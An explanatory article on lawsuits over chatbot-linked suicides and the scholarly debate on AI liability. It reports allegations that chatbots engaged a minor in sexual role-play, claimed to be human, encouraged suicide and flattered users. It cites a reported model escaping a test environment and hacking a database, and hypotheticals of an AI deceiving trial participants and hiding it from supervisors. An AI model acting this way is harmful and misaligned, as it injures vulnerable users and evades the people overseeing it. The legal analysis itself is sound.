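# Matthew Bergman's chatbot suits and the debate over governing AI by tort law

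## The suits, the Garcia ruling and what the courts have decided

Matthew Bergman is an American trial lawyer who founded the Social Media Victims Law Center, a Seattle firm that sues technology companies on behalf of people, many of them children, who say an online product injured them. Since October 2024, the firm has helped bring suits over suicides and psychological harm against two chatbot makers, Character Technologies (Character.AI) and OpenAI (ChatGPT). The suits rest on tort law, under which an injured person can sue whoever wrongfully caused the injury. US tort law is mostly state law, and judges made most of it. Scholars and policy writers now use the suits as evidence in a debate over how to govern AI developers. Some think courts can do this by applying ordinary injury law. Others think it requires ex ante regulation, meaning rules such as licensing, testing or audits that apply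 before any harm occurs.

### Suing over design

Bergman spent most of his career on asbestos cases. These often turned on what manufacturers knew about a material and did not tell the people who worked with it, and plaintiffs' lawyers proved much of this from the companies' own files. He founded the Law Center in 2021 to use the same branch of law, product liability, against social media companies. Product liability holds makers and sellers responsible for injuries caused by defects in a product's manufacture, design or warnings. In a November 2025 petition in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), in San Francisco Superior Court, his firm and its usual partner, the litigation group Tech Justice Law Project (now Tech Justice Law), described their work as applying "traditional product liability concepts" to technology companies.

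Plaintiffs attack design and avoid content as far as possible largely because of Section 230. This 1996 federal provision shields online services from liability for content that others supply, by barring anyone from treating the service as its "publisher or speaker". A parent whose child had seen posts encouraging self-harm therefore had a poor case if the complaint was about the posts, because other users wrote them. But the company itself chose the recommendation algorithm and the notifications, and it decided whether to check users' ages. In 2021 a federal appeals court accepted a similar argument in *Lemmon v. Snap*, a suit over a Snapchat filter that displayed the user's speed. The court reasoned that the parents of young men who died in a high-speed crash were suing Snap as the filter's designer, and that Section 230 did not protect it in that role.

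California's courts have since let the same approach proceed to trial against social media companies. In November 2025 a state judge again rejected the Section 230 defence and sent three cases about young users' mental health to bellwether trials, test cases chosen from a larger group (Atkins, 2025, *Social Media Apps Must Face Jury After Section 230 Loss*). A jury in that litigation has now returned a verdict in the case of a plaintiff known as K.G.M.

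Section 230 looks like less of an obstacle in chatbot suits, since the company's own model composes the words. The National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) predicts that AI companies will raise the defence anyway and that it is highly unlikely to succeed. Bergman still sues over design partly because courts have long refused to treat words and ideas as products, and because companies can invoke the First Amendment when a plaintiff sues over words. A complaint about the missing age check is less vulnerable to both objections, and the first chatbot case shows how much can depend on that.

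### The Garcia complaint

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google in federal court in Orlando in October 2024. Bergman's firm and the Tech Justice Law Project represented her. By their account it was the first wrongful death suit in the country against an AI company.

This account follows Garcia's allegations, as Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida summarized them in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025). Garcia's son, Sewell Setzer III, began using Character.AI in April 2023, when he was 14. The app lets users talk with chatbots that play characters. He talked mostly with ones modelled on *Game of Thrones*, and the conversations became romantic and sexual. Within a couple of months he was withdrawing from his family, and he quit his basketball team. He wrote in a journal that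 he could not go a day without the character he felt he had fallen in love with. A therapist who did not know about the app attributed his troubles to social media. In February 2024 his parents took away his phone. Five days later he found it and told the character he could come home to her "right now". The chatbot urged him to do so, and he died by suicide moments afterwards.

Garcia's suit is a useful introduction to the law because she pleaded nearly every available claim. Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care towards someone to whom the defendant owed a duty of care. Without that duty there is no claim, however careless the defendant was. To establish it, Garcia relied on what the defendants knew. She alleged that in 2021 Google cited its safety and fairness policies in refusing to release LaMDA, an earlier chatbot that Shazeer and De Freitas had helped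 build there. She also alleged that Google employees had warned that people would read too much meaning into such a system's text. The two engineers then left Google and released their own chatbot.

A product has a design defect if its design, rather than a flaw in one unit, makes it unreasonably dangerous. Garcia pointed out that the app did not confirm users' ages, gave them no way to report a problem and did not let them exclude indecent content. Its characters also stuttered and said "uhm", showed an ellipsis as if typing, and often insisted they were real people when asked. In a failure-to-warn claim, the plaintiff argues that the maker did not tell users about a risk it knew or should have known about. The app was rated for ages 12 and up until August 2024, and Garcia alleged that she would have kept her son off it had she known the danger.

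She also invoked strict liability, which in a product case requires the plaintiff to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury, but not that the maker was careless. That makes the claim attractive, but it is open only to someone injured by a *product*. Florida's courts take their rule from the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a legal treatise whose examples of products include a car, a water heater and a chair.

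### What the judge allowed and what she dismissed

The defendants asked Conway to throw the whole case out. In an order signed on 20 May 2025 she dismissed one claim and let the rest proceed.

Character Technologies argued that its app was a service rather than a product. Conway found that courts were divided over how to classify virtual platforms. A California state court had said Facebook was more like a service, while a federal court in the same state had compared certain functions of social media apps to tangible property. She followed a Florida trial court's decision about Lyft's app for drivers, which a plaintiff blamed for distracting the driver who hit him. That court had treated the app as a product, but not the information it delivered. Garcia's complaint objected both to what the characters said about sex and suicide and to how the company had built the app. Conway held that Character.AI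 is a product insofar as the claims arise from defects in the app, but not insofar as they arise from ideas or expressions within it. She added that the harmful conversations "were only possible because of the alleged design defects". A later court could easily doubt that reasoning, since nearly any harmful sentence from a chatbot is possible only because of some design choice. If that is enough, the exception for ideas excludes few claims.

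On negligence, Garcia lost one argument about duty and won another. Florida law does not usually hold anyone responsible for another person's suicide unless they had taken custody of that person, as a hospital does. Garcia conceded that nobody had custody of Sewell. She suggested that control over the app was enough, but Conway found no authority for that. Florida also recognises a duty whenever someone's conduct creates a general and foreseeable risk to others that they can control. Releasing the app to the public, with the knowledge Garcia alleged, met that test. This duty is broad because it comes from the release and does not depend on the company's relationship with any particular user. But it is a rule of Florida law, so plaintiffs in other states will have to establish a duty under the law that applies there.

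Conway let the failure-to-warn claim proceed, rejecting the defendants' argument that a plaintiff must plead a history of heeding warnings. She also allowed a claim under Florida's consumer protection statute, based on characters that insisted they were human, some of which had labels such as "Psychologist". A third surviving claim was negligence per se, which is negligence shown by breach of a statute. The statute in this case prohibits simulating sexual activity online for a child under 16, and Conway kept the claim mainly because neither side had offered more than bare assertion on whether the chats counted as simulated sexual activity. She also allowed a claim for unjust enrichment over Sewell's subscription fees and personal data.

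The judge dismissed one claim, for intentional infliction of emotional distress, without leave to amend. Florida courts reserve it for outrageous conduct, which typically involves offensive physical contact, and everything here happened through a screen. Even if the conduct had been outrageous, the claim would have failed because the defendants directed that conduct at Sewell and his mother was not present.

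Google's position may matter more for the rest of the industry. Google said that it had neither made nor distributed Character.AI. Conway held that Garcia had alleged enough to treat Google as the maker of a component part, because Garcia claimed that the underlying model was first built at Google and that the app could not have existed without Google's chips and cloud services. It would not have been enough to allege that Character.AI used similar technology that Google had made public. Conway also allowed a claim that Google had aided and abetted the wrong, which requires actual knowledge. She thought a court could infer that knowledge from Google's internal research on LaMDA's dangers. She put off deciding whether a Florida court had jurisdiction over Character.AI's two founders, to give Garcia time to gather evidence.

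The defendants' broadest argument rested on the First Amendment. Conway let them assert their users' right to receive speech but was "not prepared", at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output is speech. FIRE, a free-speech group, criticises that refusal in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* as based on a cursory analysis.

The order allowed Garcia to continue her suit and to demand the companies' internal documents. Commentators have sometimes overstated it. Slides from George Mason University (2026), for example, repeat a journalist's description of it as AI's "Big Tobacco Moment". A judge deciding a motion to dismiss assumes that everything in the complaint is true and asks whether the law would then offer a remedy. Conway heard no evidence and did not find that the app was defective, that it caused Sewell's death or that Google knew anything. She also left open the possibility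 that the output would turn out to be speech once the parties had argued the point properly. A federal trial judge's reading of Florida law does not bind other courts.

### Settlement and bankruptcy

Google and Character.AI settled the first group of family suits in January 2026 on undisclosed terms, according to *AI Chatbot Lawsuits*, a guide by Morgan & Morgan, which itself represents plaintiffs. Garcia therefore never had to prove her case. The think tank AEI quotes a joint statement in which Character.AI and Bergman's firm credited the company with "innovative and decisive steps" on teenagers' safety. As FIRE notes, a defendant in federal court has no automatic right to immediately appeal a judge's refusal to dismiss a case. The settlement therefore left Conway's much-cited order in place without a trial.

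The Star's *After deaths, lawsuits against AI companies test a new strategy* (2026) reports that Character.AI had by then changed its safety practices and barred children from its chatbots after the Setzer litigation. Meetali Jain, who directs Tech Justice Law, used this to persuade another family that suing could achieve what publicity had not. The changes are fair evidence that suits can influence a company, but press coverage and regulators' attention came at the same time, and nobody can say which of the three caused them.

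On 12 October 2026 Character.AI filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy to sell itself under court supervision. *An Update on Character.ai* (Character.AI Team, 2026) attributed the filing to "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds", without ranking them or naming any suit. The company expected to complete a sale by early December and said it would wind the platform down if no suitable bid came. Disney agreed to pay $20 million for a non-exclusive licence to Character.AI's intellectual property, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. A Chapter 11 filing halts most litigation against the company that files. In their 2025 petition, Bergman's firm and its partner had mentioned several more families whose claims against Character.AI they had yet to file.

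### The cases against OpenAI

By then most of the litigation had moved to California. On 6 November 2025 Bergman's firm and the Tech Justice Law Project filed seven suits there against OpenAI, on behalf of six adults and a 17-year-old, Amaurie Lacey. Four of the seven had died by suicide. According to Fortune (2025), the plaintiffs allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was sycophantic (inclined to flatter and agree with users) and psychologically manipulative. Their claims include negligence, wrongful death, assisted suicide and involuntary manslaughter.

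The petition applies the design method to a second product, ChatGPT. The lawyers objected to its persistent memory, which "stockpiled intimate personal details", its human mannerisms, its tendency to affirm whatever the user felt and its constant availability. OpenAI chose these features, and the lawyers can describe them without quoting any conversations.

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself, brought the best-known case against OpenAI. They sued through the Edelson firm and the Tech Justice Law Project, not through Bergman, though press accounts often conflate their suit with his suits.

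| Suit | Who brought it | Where it stands |
|---|---|---|
| *Garcia* (October 2024) | Bergman's firm, Tech Justice Law Project | Settled, January 2026 |
| *Raine* (2025) | Edelson, Tech Justice Law Project | Coordinated in San Francisco |
| Seven OpenAI suits (November 2025) | Bergman's firm, Tech Justice Law Project | Coordinated in San Francisco |
| *First County Bank* (2025) | Edelson | Coordinated in San Francisco |
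| Federal murder-suicide case | Hagens Berman | Judge refused to pause it, April 2026 |
| *Habib* (October 2026) | Bergman's firm, Tech Justice Law | Expected to join the San Francisco cases |
| *Hill* and *Works* (October 2026) | McKool Smith, Tech Justice Law | Expected to join the San Francisco cases |

Coordination puts related cases from different California counties before one judge for their preparatory stages. Bergman's side asked for it, and OpenAI supported the request. The plaintiffs in *Raine* and *First County Bank* opposed it. The Raines may have objected to the delay, since theirs was the oldest case and the order of 3 February 2026 stayed all of them until a coordination judge took over. Published counts of the cases differ. The order of the Superior Court of California, County of San Francisco, lists 12: the eight in the petition, including *Raine*, and four that came in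 later. Mealey's *California Court Coordinates 10 Product Liability Actions Involving ChatGPT* (2026) counts an "initial batch" of 10, but it describes the next step, the state Judicial Council's approval of the arrangement in March. The proceeding is titled *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (JCCP 5431). The petitioners had proposed "ChatGPT Psychological Harm Litigation", but the court's choice of title is not a ruling that ChatGPT is a product.

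OpenAI denies that ChatGPT is a product. Its filings call it a "software based service", a label that would be decisive if a court accepted it, according to a National Law Review article. The same article raises a difficulty that Conway did not have to face. Plaintiffs ordinarily prove a design defect by identifying what was wrong with the design, and developers may answer that no one can trace a given reply from a language model to a particular piece of programming.

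OpenAI also disputes causation. In its answer to the Raines, it argued that Adam's death "was not caused by ChatGPT", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). It said that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had told it of suicidal thoughts going back several years before he used it. Causation may be the hardest part of any suicide case for a plaintiff to prove, and the *Garcia* order doesn't help plaintiffs prove it, because Conway had to take causation as pleaded. In a Florida federal case over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

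The rulings on OpenAI so far concern where and when the cases will proceed. In April 2026 a federal judge, Richard Seeborg, refused to dismiss or pause the Hagens Berman suit because the parallel state proceedings would not resolve all of its claims, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). At a San Francisco hearing in July, plaintiffs' lawyers told the court to expect about two dozen suits to become 50 or more, Swift (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*.

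*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) counts thirteen new complaints on 13 and 14 October. Eight came from state attorneys general, one was a proposed class action over children's data, and four were private suits in San Francisco. Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three of the private suits together, and Bergman's firm is co-counsel in one of those three. That suit concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who, his lawyers say, had no history of mental health problems. They allege that ChatGPT drew him unprompted into philosophical conversations that persuaded him that life was suffering and death was freedom. His father told KQED that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions (*Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom*, 2026).

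*Habib* looks like a severe test of Bergman's method. On the family's own account, a set of ideas harmed the boy, and Conway left ideas outside product liability. The lawyers have still pleaded it as a design case about weak safeguards and a system built to maximise engagement, and Bergman's public complaint is that OpenAI let a child into "discussions far beyond his age and maturity". A court could accept that, since an age limit is a design choice, or it could decide that the claim is really about the philosophical ideas. As of KQED's report on 1 December 2026, the families did not yet know whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible.

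### Bergman on legislation

Bergman sues under existing law, but he also wants Congress to pass new laws. He supports the Kids Online Safety Act, a bill that would require online platforms to take reasonable care in designing features that minors use. He also supports the GUARD Act, a bill introduced in 2025 that would make chatbot companies verify ages and bar minors from using AI companions. His complaints accuse the companies of failing to do much of what these bills would require, and a statute would spare each family from having to prove that the companies should have done it. In the 2025 petition, his firm and its partner listed the "complete lack of regulatory or industry oversight" among the reasons ChatGPT's users were in danger.

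## Product liability or negligence: what scholars draw from the suits

Bergman's complaints plead both product liability and negligence, so a family can proceed on one claim if a judge rejects the other. Scholars who treat the suits as a way of governing AI developers tend to prefer one of the two, because they cover different conduct. Jurors in a product liability case judge the product the company sold, while jurors in a negligence case judge how the company behaved, including in matters that never reached a customer.

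### Drugs as a model

In *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, Catherine Sharkey (2024), a law professor at New York University, proposes treating AI as US law treats drugs and medical devices. A drug maker has to satisfy the Food and Drug Administration before it sells a drug, and patients can still sue over injuries afterwards. Sharkey wants close review of AI before release, then product liability suits over harm that the review missed.

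The second stage exists because a regulator cannot know every risk when it approves a drug. Many more people, and more varied people, take the drug once it is on sale than took part in its trials, so new risks appear. The maker is best placed to notice them, and the prospect of a failure-to-warn suit gives it a reason to keep looking. The regulator can then tighten its requirements in response to what the maker finds. Sharkey calls this the "information-forcing" role of product liability. The first stage did not exist for AI when she wrote, and she recommended product liability as a transitional strategy that would produce the knowledge regulators need.

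All of this assumes that AI is a product. Sharkey argues that courts should ask whether the reasons for product liability apply, chiefly mass production and the risk of widespread harm, rather than whether software is tangible. She considers ChatGPT a product because it runs on the same code for everyone, while a model tuned on one law firm's documents looks more like a service. She also argues that component makers can be liable, which is how Judge Conway treated Google in *Garcia*.

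### The K.G.M. verdict

In K.G.M.'s social media case, the California court dismissed all four of her product liability counts before trial, according to SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*. The court reasoned that social media platforms are services rather than products because nobody can touch them, and that everyone uses them differently. It said the principles of negligence were "better suited to providing legal regulation of this new technology".

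Her negligence case went to a jury, which deliberated for more than 40 hours and found Meta and YouTube negligent in the design or operation of their platforms (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026). Ten of the twelve jurors sided with her on every question about negligence and failure to warn (Good Morning America). The jury awarded $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, with Meta to pay 70% (Michigan Public, *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial*, 2026). The judge refused in June to overturn the verdict (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026), and both companies have appealed (Twin Cities News Talk, *Meta And YouTube Appeal Social Media Addiction Verdict*, 2026).

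Other judges applying California law have been more open to product claims. One called the choice between product and service a "false dichotomy" in a suit over Snapchat and declined to settle it before hearing evidence. SCOCAblog argues that courts should go further because without strict liability, social media companies would have no incentive to make their platforms less addictive. The verdict casts doubt on that claim, since it imposed $6 million in damages for negligence while thousands of similar suits were pending. The verdict also matters for the cases in San Francisco, where OpenAI calls ChatGPT a service. If the judge agrees, the families would lose their product claims but could still go to trial on negligence.

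### Where product liability falls short

Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, thinks negligence should be the main basis for liability in any case. His *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists *Garcia*, *Raine* and *Shamblin* among the first major batch of tort suits over foundation models, the general-purpose models on which chatbots run. *Shamblin* is one of the seven suits that Bergman's firm and its partner filed in November 2025. Ramakrishnan accepts that courts may reasonably add product liability to negligence, but gives three reasons why it cannot replace negligence.

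He first argues that negligence covers more cases than product liability. Product liability applies only when someone sells or commercially distributes a product, and a developer can do great harm without doing either. Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, for anyone to download. If a developer does this with no commercial motive, product liability almost certainly does not apply, even if the model later induces a teenager to self-harm because nobody tested it properly. It also does not apply when a thief takes the weights from a badly guarded server, or in internal deployment, when a developer runs a model for its own purposes without releasing it. As an example of internal deployment, Ramakrishnan cites a July 2026 incident in which an OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and hacked into another company's database. Negligence covers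 all these cases because anyone who creates a foreseeable risk of physical harm ordinarily owes a duty of care.

Courts could define "distribution" more broadly to fill the gap. But product liability extends to everyone in the chain of distribution, so a hobbyist who built a free app on a free model could become liable along with the model's developer.

Ramakrishnan's second reason is that a focus on design may distract jurors from what went wrong. In a typical design defect case in California, jurors weigh the design's risks against its benefits and consider whether a safer design was feasible. That works well if the complaint is that the company instructed its model to please users at all costs, but badly if the company tested too little or its staff missed signs of misuse. Developers don't design a model's weights in the ordinary sense, since they find them through automated trial and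 error. Sharkey has argued that plaintiffs can cite choices about testing and training data in a product claim. Ramakrishnan agrees, but thinks jurors would judge those choices more clearly if asked whether the company took reasonable care.

Product liability developed to protect consumers, and one common test of a defect is what an ordinary consumer would expect. Ramakrishnan cites a federal case in which a criminal had turned fertiliser into a weapon. The victim's claim against the manufacturer failed because the fertiliser was no less safe than a farmer would expect. AI developers face similar conflicts between the interests of their customers and those of other people. Training a model to refuse dangerous questions about viruses makes it less useful to biologists but protects people who may never use it.

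Few of these objections apply to Bergman's own cases, because Character.AI and OpenAI released their chatbots commercially and the people harmed were users. This also makes the suits weak evidence that tort law can govern what a developer does with a model it never releases.

### A wider duty and a malfunction rule

Negligence also has a gap, because courts readily recognise a duty to avoid causing physical injury but recognise a duty to avoid causing emotional distress or purely financial loss only in narrow circumstances. A child who suffers severe distress after a chatbot draws them into sexual conversations may therefore have no negligence claim. This could be a serious problem for those of Bergman's clients who survived.

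Ramakrishnan proposes that developers should have to take reasonable care not to release a model that does things which would be a crime or an intentional tort if a person did them. This duty would cover a model that defrauds someone or sexually abuses a child in conversation. He argues that many developers have already promised governments to guard against such behaviour. He also compares developers to employers. New York's highest court has let a fraud victim sue an investment bank for negligently supervising the employee responsible, and a developer makes its model, whereas an employer only hires its staff. He opposes a general duty to avoid distressing people, which might have let some users sue over their grief when OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o model in August 2025.

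A duty that borrows from intentional torts also takes on their limits. Conway dismissed Garcia's claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress partly because the conduct took place through a screen. A plaintiff using Ramakrishnan's duty in Florida would face the same problem and probably do better to rely on the criminal law protecting children from sexual exploitation.

Ramakrishnan's other proposal, a "behavioral malfunction doctrine", would make negligence easier to prove. A plaintiff in a negligence case must show breach, the defendant's failure to take reasonable care. This usually requires expensive experts, and many people who understand frontier models have worked for the companies that make them or depend on those companies for access. Under the doctrine, a plaintiff who showed that a model had behaved in a clearly flawed way could take the case to a jury without further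 evidence of breach, and jurors could infer carelessness but would not have to. Courts already allow a similar inference in negligence when an accident is of a kind that ordinarily results from carelessness, and in product liability when a product plainly malfunctions. In a more aggressive version, the developer would have to prove that it had been careful.

Ramakrishnan suggests two main ways to identify a malfunction. The first is to ask whether the behaviour would be seriously unlawful if a human did it. An adult who had the sexual conversations alleged in *Garcia* with a 14-year-old might well be committing a crime. The final exchange is more ambiguous. According to the complaint, when Sewell asked what would happen if he came home right now, the character replied "please do, my sweet king". A person who wrote that would be encouraging suicide only if they understood what "home" meant.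 Garcia's lawyers could point to their allegation that the chatbot had earlier asked Sewell whether he had a plan for suicide.

The second way is to ask whether the model violated a clear expectation of safety, which suits Garcia's case better. Parents do not expect an app rated for 12-year-olds to engage in sexual role-play with a child or to answer a suicidal child that way. On either basis, she could have reached a jury on breach without an expert to explain how the company trained or tested its model. She would still have had to prove causation, and the sexual conversations, though the clearest malfunction, may be less useful for that than the last message, which was closer to the death.

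Ramakrishnan expects plaintiffs with facts this bad to find enough evidence of carelessness even without his rule. The rule would help them mainly by making their suits cheaper and more predictable, which would raise the value of settlements. That benefit matters because the leading case in the field settled.

### Whether liability brings out information

Ramakrishnan disagrees with Sharkey most sharply about information. A company that studies the dangers of its product creates evidence that plaintiffs can use to show that the product causes harm and that the company knew it. Proof that the company knew can also lead to punitive damages. A self-interested company may therefore prefer not to study the dangers. Ramakrishnan finds this especially worrying in AI, because society relies on developers to discover what their models can do.

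In *Garcia*, the claim that Google knew of the danger would have been weaker without Google's internal research on LaMDA. But a company that investigates can also cite its diligence as evidence of reasonable care, as OpenAI does when it tells the Raines that it tested GPT-4o thoroughly.

Sharkey's example depends on a regulator, which narrows the gap between the two positions. Drug makers have to run trials and update their labels whether or not anyone sues, so they can't easily choose not to look for harm. AI developers face much weaker requirements. Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could impose extra damages on developers who fail to investigate and disclose harm or to hire independent auditors, but he doubts that this would be enough. He concludes that the law must require developers to investigate risks in advance, with independent parties checking that they do. In 2024 he argued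 in *The Wall Street Journal* that such regulation might be premature, but he changed his mind because dangerous capabilities have since begun to emerge.

Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, draws nearly the opposite conclusion. He argues that new technologies regularly provoke wonder, then fear, then badly written statutes, and that courts should be left to adapt general principles instead. Judges handled early elevator accidents with the ordinary duty of care, but legislatures still passed detailed rules, such as Minnesota's requirement for licensed elevator attendants only in cities of more than 50,000 people. Dickinson thinks legislators know too little about where a technology is going, that large companies end up shaping the rules, and that agencies are slow to revise them. He admits that fault can be hard to assign when an opaque AI system causes an accident, but he thinks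 existing law offers several ways to respond, including leaving some losses with the people who suffer them.

His examples of AI liability are mostly vehicle crashes and false statements about named people, where the victim usually knows that something has happened and can sue. Ramakrishnan is concerned with dangers that only the developer is in a position to find, and judges slowly adapting the law does not help much if nobody brings those dangers to court.

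Henson's *Artificial Intelligence, Judicial Evolution, and Insurance* (2026), which opens with Sewell Setzer's death, focuses more on who will pay. She argues that courts have begun to let claims over injuries caused by algorithms proceed past the early stages at which they used to fail, and that this will inevitably create demand for specialised insurance. Ordinary business policies typically do not cover mental and emotional harm, and they exclude sexual misconduct, so much of what Garcia alleged would fall outside them. Her evidence for the shift is largely rulings on whether a case may proceed. Those rulings may be enough to worry an insurer, because defending a case is expensive even if the company wins, but they are weak evidence of how often plaintiffs will win.

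### Causation and speech

Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, thinks OpenAI's defences have merit. Most of the suits against it allege complex psychological effects, and he told *The New York Times* that "trying to reverse-engineer a single cause is just not possible in most cases". This is a reasonable description of suicide, but tort law does not require a single cause. The jurors in K.G.M.'s case had to decide only whether each company's negligence was a substantial factor in her harm, and they found that it was. Ramakrishnan adds that judges often require less proof of causation when the evidence of carelessness is strong. His main example is asbestos litigation, Bergman's old field. A family must still persuade a jury that the chatbot made a difference, which will be harder if the user already had a history of suicidal thoughts.

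An experiment by Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) suggests another difficulty. The researchers asked 199 Americans to act as mock jurors. Each judged two of four scenarios in which generative AI contributed to an accidental harm: a fake kidnapping, a weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and a loss of business data. The jurors first divided the fault among the victim, the user, the company that deployed the AI and the AI system. The researchers then told them that an AI system cannot legally bear fault and asked them to divide it again. In a third round, the jurors learned how their percentages would change what each party paid or received.

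Of the 190 participants who passed the attention checks in both scenarios, 69 (36%) gave the AI some of the fault at least once. When they had to reassign the AI's share, they gave some of it to the victim, the user or both in 71 of the 97 judgments that had blamed the AI (73%). That figure is based on the assumption that the company should have absorbed the whole share. If everyone's share should instead have grown in proportion, the victim or user still received extra blame in 27% of cases. Learning about the financial consequences rarely changed participants' minds in ways that mattered legally.

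None of the experiment's scenarios involved a chatbot and a suicide, and the participants did not deliberate together as real jurors do. In most of Bergman's cases, the victim is also the user, so blame shifted to that person would reduce what the family recovers. But jurors may be much less willing to blame a dead child than a careless office worker, which the experiment did not test.

Goldman also objects that chatbot output is protected speech, because the people at a chatbot company make choices about what it will say, much as publishers do. Bergman disagrees in Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* (2025). He calls the technology "purely a process of statistical correlation" and says that once a chatbot has its rough parameters, "it's on its own". Each argument also creates a problem for the side that makes it. Goldman's makes it easier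 to hold a company responsible for its engineers' choices, while Bergman's makes it harder to say that the company's design caused a particular reply.

Bergman was answering Becca Branum of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group. She warned that if chatbot output had no constitutional protection, a government could dictate its political content, for example by requiring chatbots to recognise only two genders. She also stressed that users have their own right to receive information. Bergman's description of the technology does not really answer this concern, because a reader can have an interest in uncensored text no matter what produced it. His second reply, that he finds it repugnant that a minor could have a constitutional right to be groomed by "a mechanistic predator", is better.

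Mary Anne Franks, a law professor at George Washington University, offers a way to accept both points. Courts can treat the output as speech and still allow liability for speech the Constitution does not protect, such as incitement or sexual exploitation. This would preserve most of what Branum wants to protect and leave Garcia's allegations about sexual conversations largely intact. It would help plaintiffs less where a chatbot only discussed death sympathetically. Eugene Volokh of Stanford's Hoover Institution points out that *Romeo and Juliet* also treats death sympathetically, and he does not think a jury should decide whether it was reasonable.

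### Whether the suits have changed the companies

Alexandra Lahav, a law professor at Cornell, sees the suits as the usual American way of dealing with new products. In the *New York Times* article that The Star republished, she says the country favours innovation first and then deals with "whatever the fallout is on the back end". Meetali Jain of Tech Justice Law calls this order the "original sin".

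Jain credits the *Garcia* suit with Character.AI's decision to bar minors, but regulators were pressing chatbot makers too. Bloomberg Government reports that by October 2025 the Federal Trade Commission had opened an inquiry into how chatbot makers protect children, state attorneys general had sent the industry a warning letter, and California had enacted a law on chatbots and suicidal content. The lawsuits may have prompted some of this pressure, in which case they deserve part of the credit even if regulators were the more immediate cause.

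The case for crediting lawsuits with the end of GPT-4o is weaker. OpenAI retired the model in February 2026, when it faced many suits that blamed the model's flattery for deaths and delusions. But according to press reports that Ramakrishnan cites, it had first withdrawn GPT-4o in early August 2025, when it released GPT-5, and brought it back after users complained. That first withdrawal came before the Raines sued on 26 August. Litigation may still have made OpenAI less willing to give in to those users a second time.

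## Strict liability: from chatbot deaths to catastrophic risk

Bergman's clients want compensation for particular deaths and injuries. Some legal scholars also want tort law to deter AI developers from risking thousands or millions of lives. Two 2024 articles on the legal website Lawfare set out the disagreement over this idea.

In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) gave tort law a subsidiary role, in which it could fill the gap until governments regulated the most capable AI systems and support the regulators afterwards. In one of their hypothetical cases, a model writes a computer worm during testing, and the worm escapes because the company contained it badly. They thought negligence law could already hold that company liable, but they doubted that liability alone would deter enough. Someone whose bank password an AI system helped to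 steal may never learn that AI was involved. Most claims settle, so precedents accumulate slowly, and a company cannot pay out more than it owns. Deterrence also depends on each company's own estimate of its risks, so the developers who take the greatest risks may be the ones who most underestimate them.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, replied that liability should be the main instrument and regulation should fill the gaps. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, starts from a negative externality, in which developers profit from risky systems while other people bear much of the risk. A government can tax carbon dioxide because it can estimate the damage a ton does. Nobody can set such a tax on a developer's decisions in advance, but victims can often trace an injury to a particular AI system. Weil would make the developer pay once an injury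 occurs and leave it to decide beforehand which precautions are worth buying, since it knows its systems better than a regulator does.

### Tigers, dynamite and near misses

Weil wants two changes to the law. The first is strict liability for developing advanced AI, on the ground that it is an abnormally dangerous activity. People who blast rock or keep a pet tiger must pay for the injuries that result, however careful they were. Weil argues in *Your AI Breaks It?* that the same rule should cover powerful systems that their makers do not understand.

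Weil thinks negligence is too narrow a standard for AI. When an SUV hits a pedestrian, a court asks whether the driver was drunk or speeding, not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether a lighter car would have been enough. He expects courts to treat AI the same way, checking whether a developer followed established safety practices but not whether it should have released the system. Because nobody yet knows how to make very capable systems reliably safe, a developer could follow every established practice and still release something dangerous.

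The second change concerns disasters too large to compensate. In 2024 Anthropic told California lawmakers that it favoured holding companies responsible for "actual catastrophes" over enforcement before harm occurs. Weil objects that a large enough catastrophe would bankrupt the company or leave no working court to sue in. He proposes punitive damages in "near-miss" cases, where a system does limited harm in a way that suggests it could have done far worse.

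Weil's example is an AI system that runs a drug trial, deceives and coerces people into taking part, and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, which is an expected loss of $2 billion. Each participant would therefore receive another $20 million. An earlier draft, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, discusses diverting part of such awards into an AI safety fund. The latest version, *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, due in the Oregon Law Review in 2027, still pairs strict liability with punitive damages.

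Suppose a precaution costs $10 million a year and lowers the yearly chance of a $100 billion disaster by 0.1 percentage points. It prevents $100 million a year in expected harm, so it is well worth taking. But a developer worth $5 billion can lose no more than $5 billion, so the precaution reduces its expected liability by only $5 million a year. A developer that cares only about money will not take it.

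Suppose the precaution also lowers the yearly chance of a small failure, one the company could afford to compensate, by 2 percentage points. If a court added $4.75 billion in damages to each small failure, the precaution would save the company an expected $95 million more a year. Together with the original $5 million, that equals the full $100 million of expected harm.

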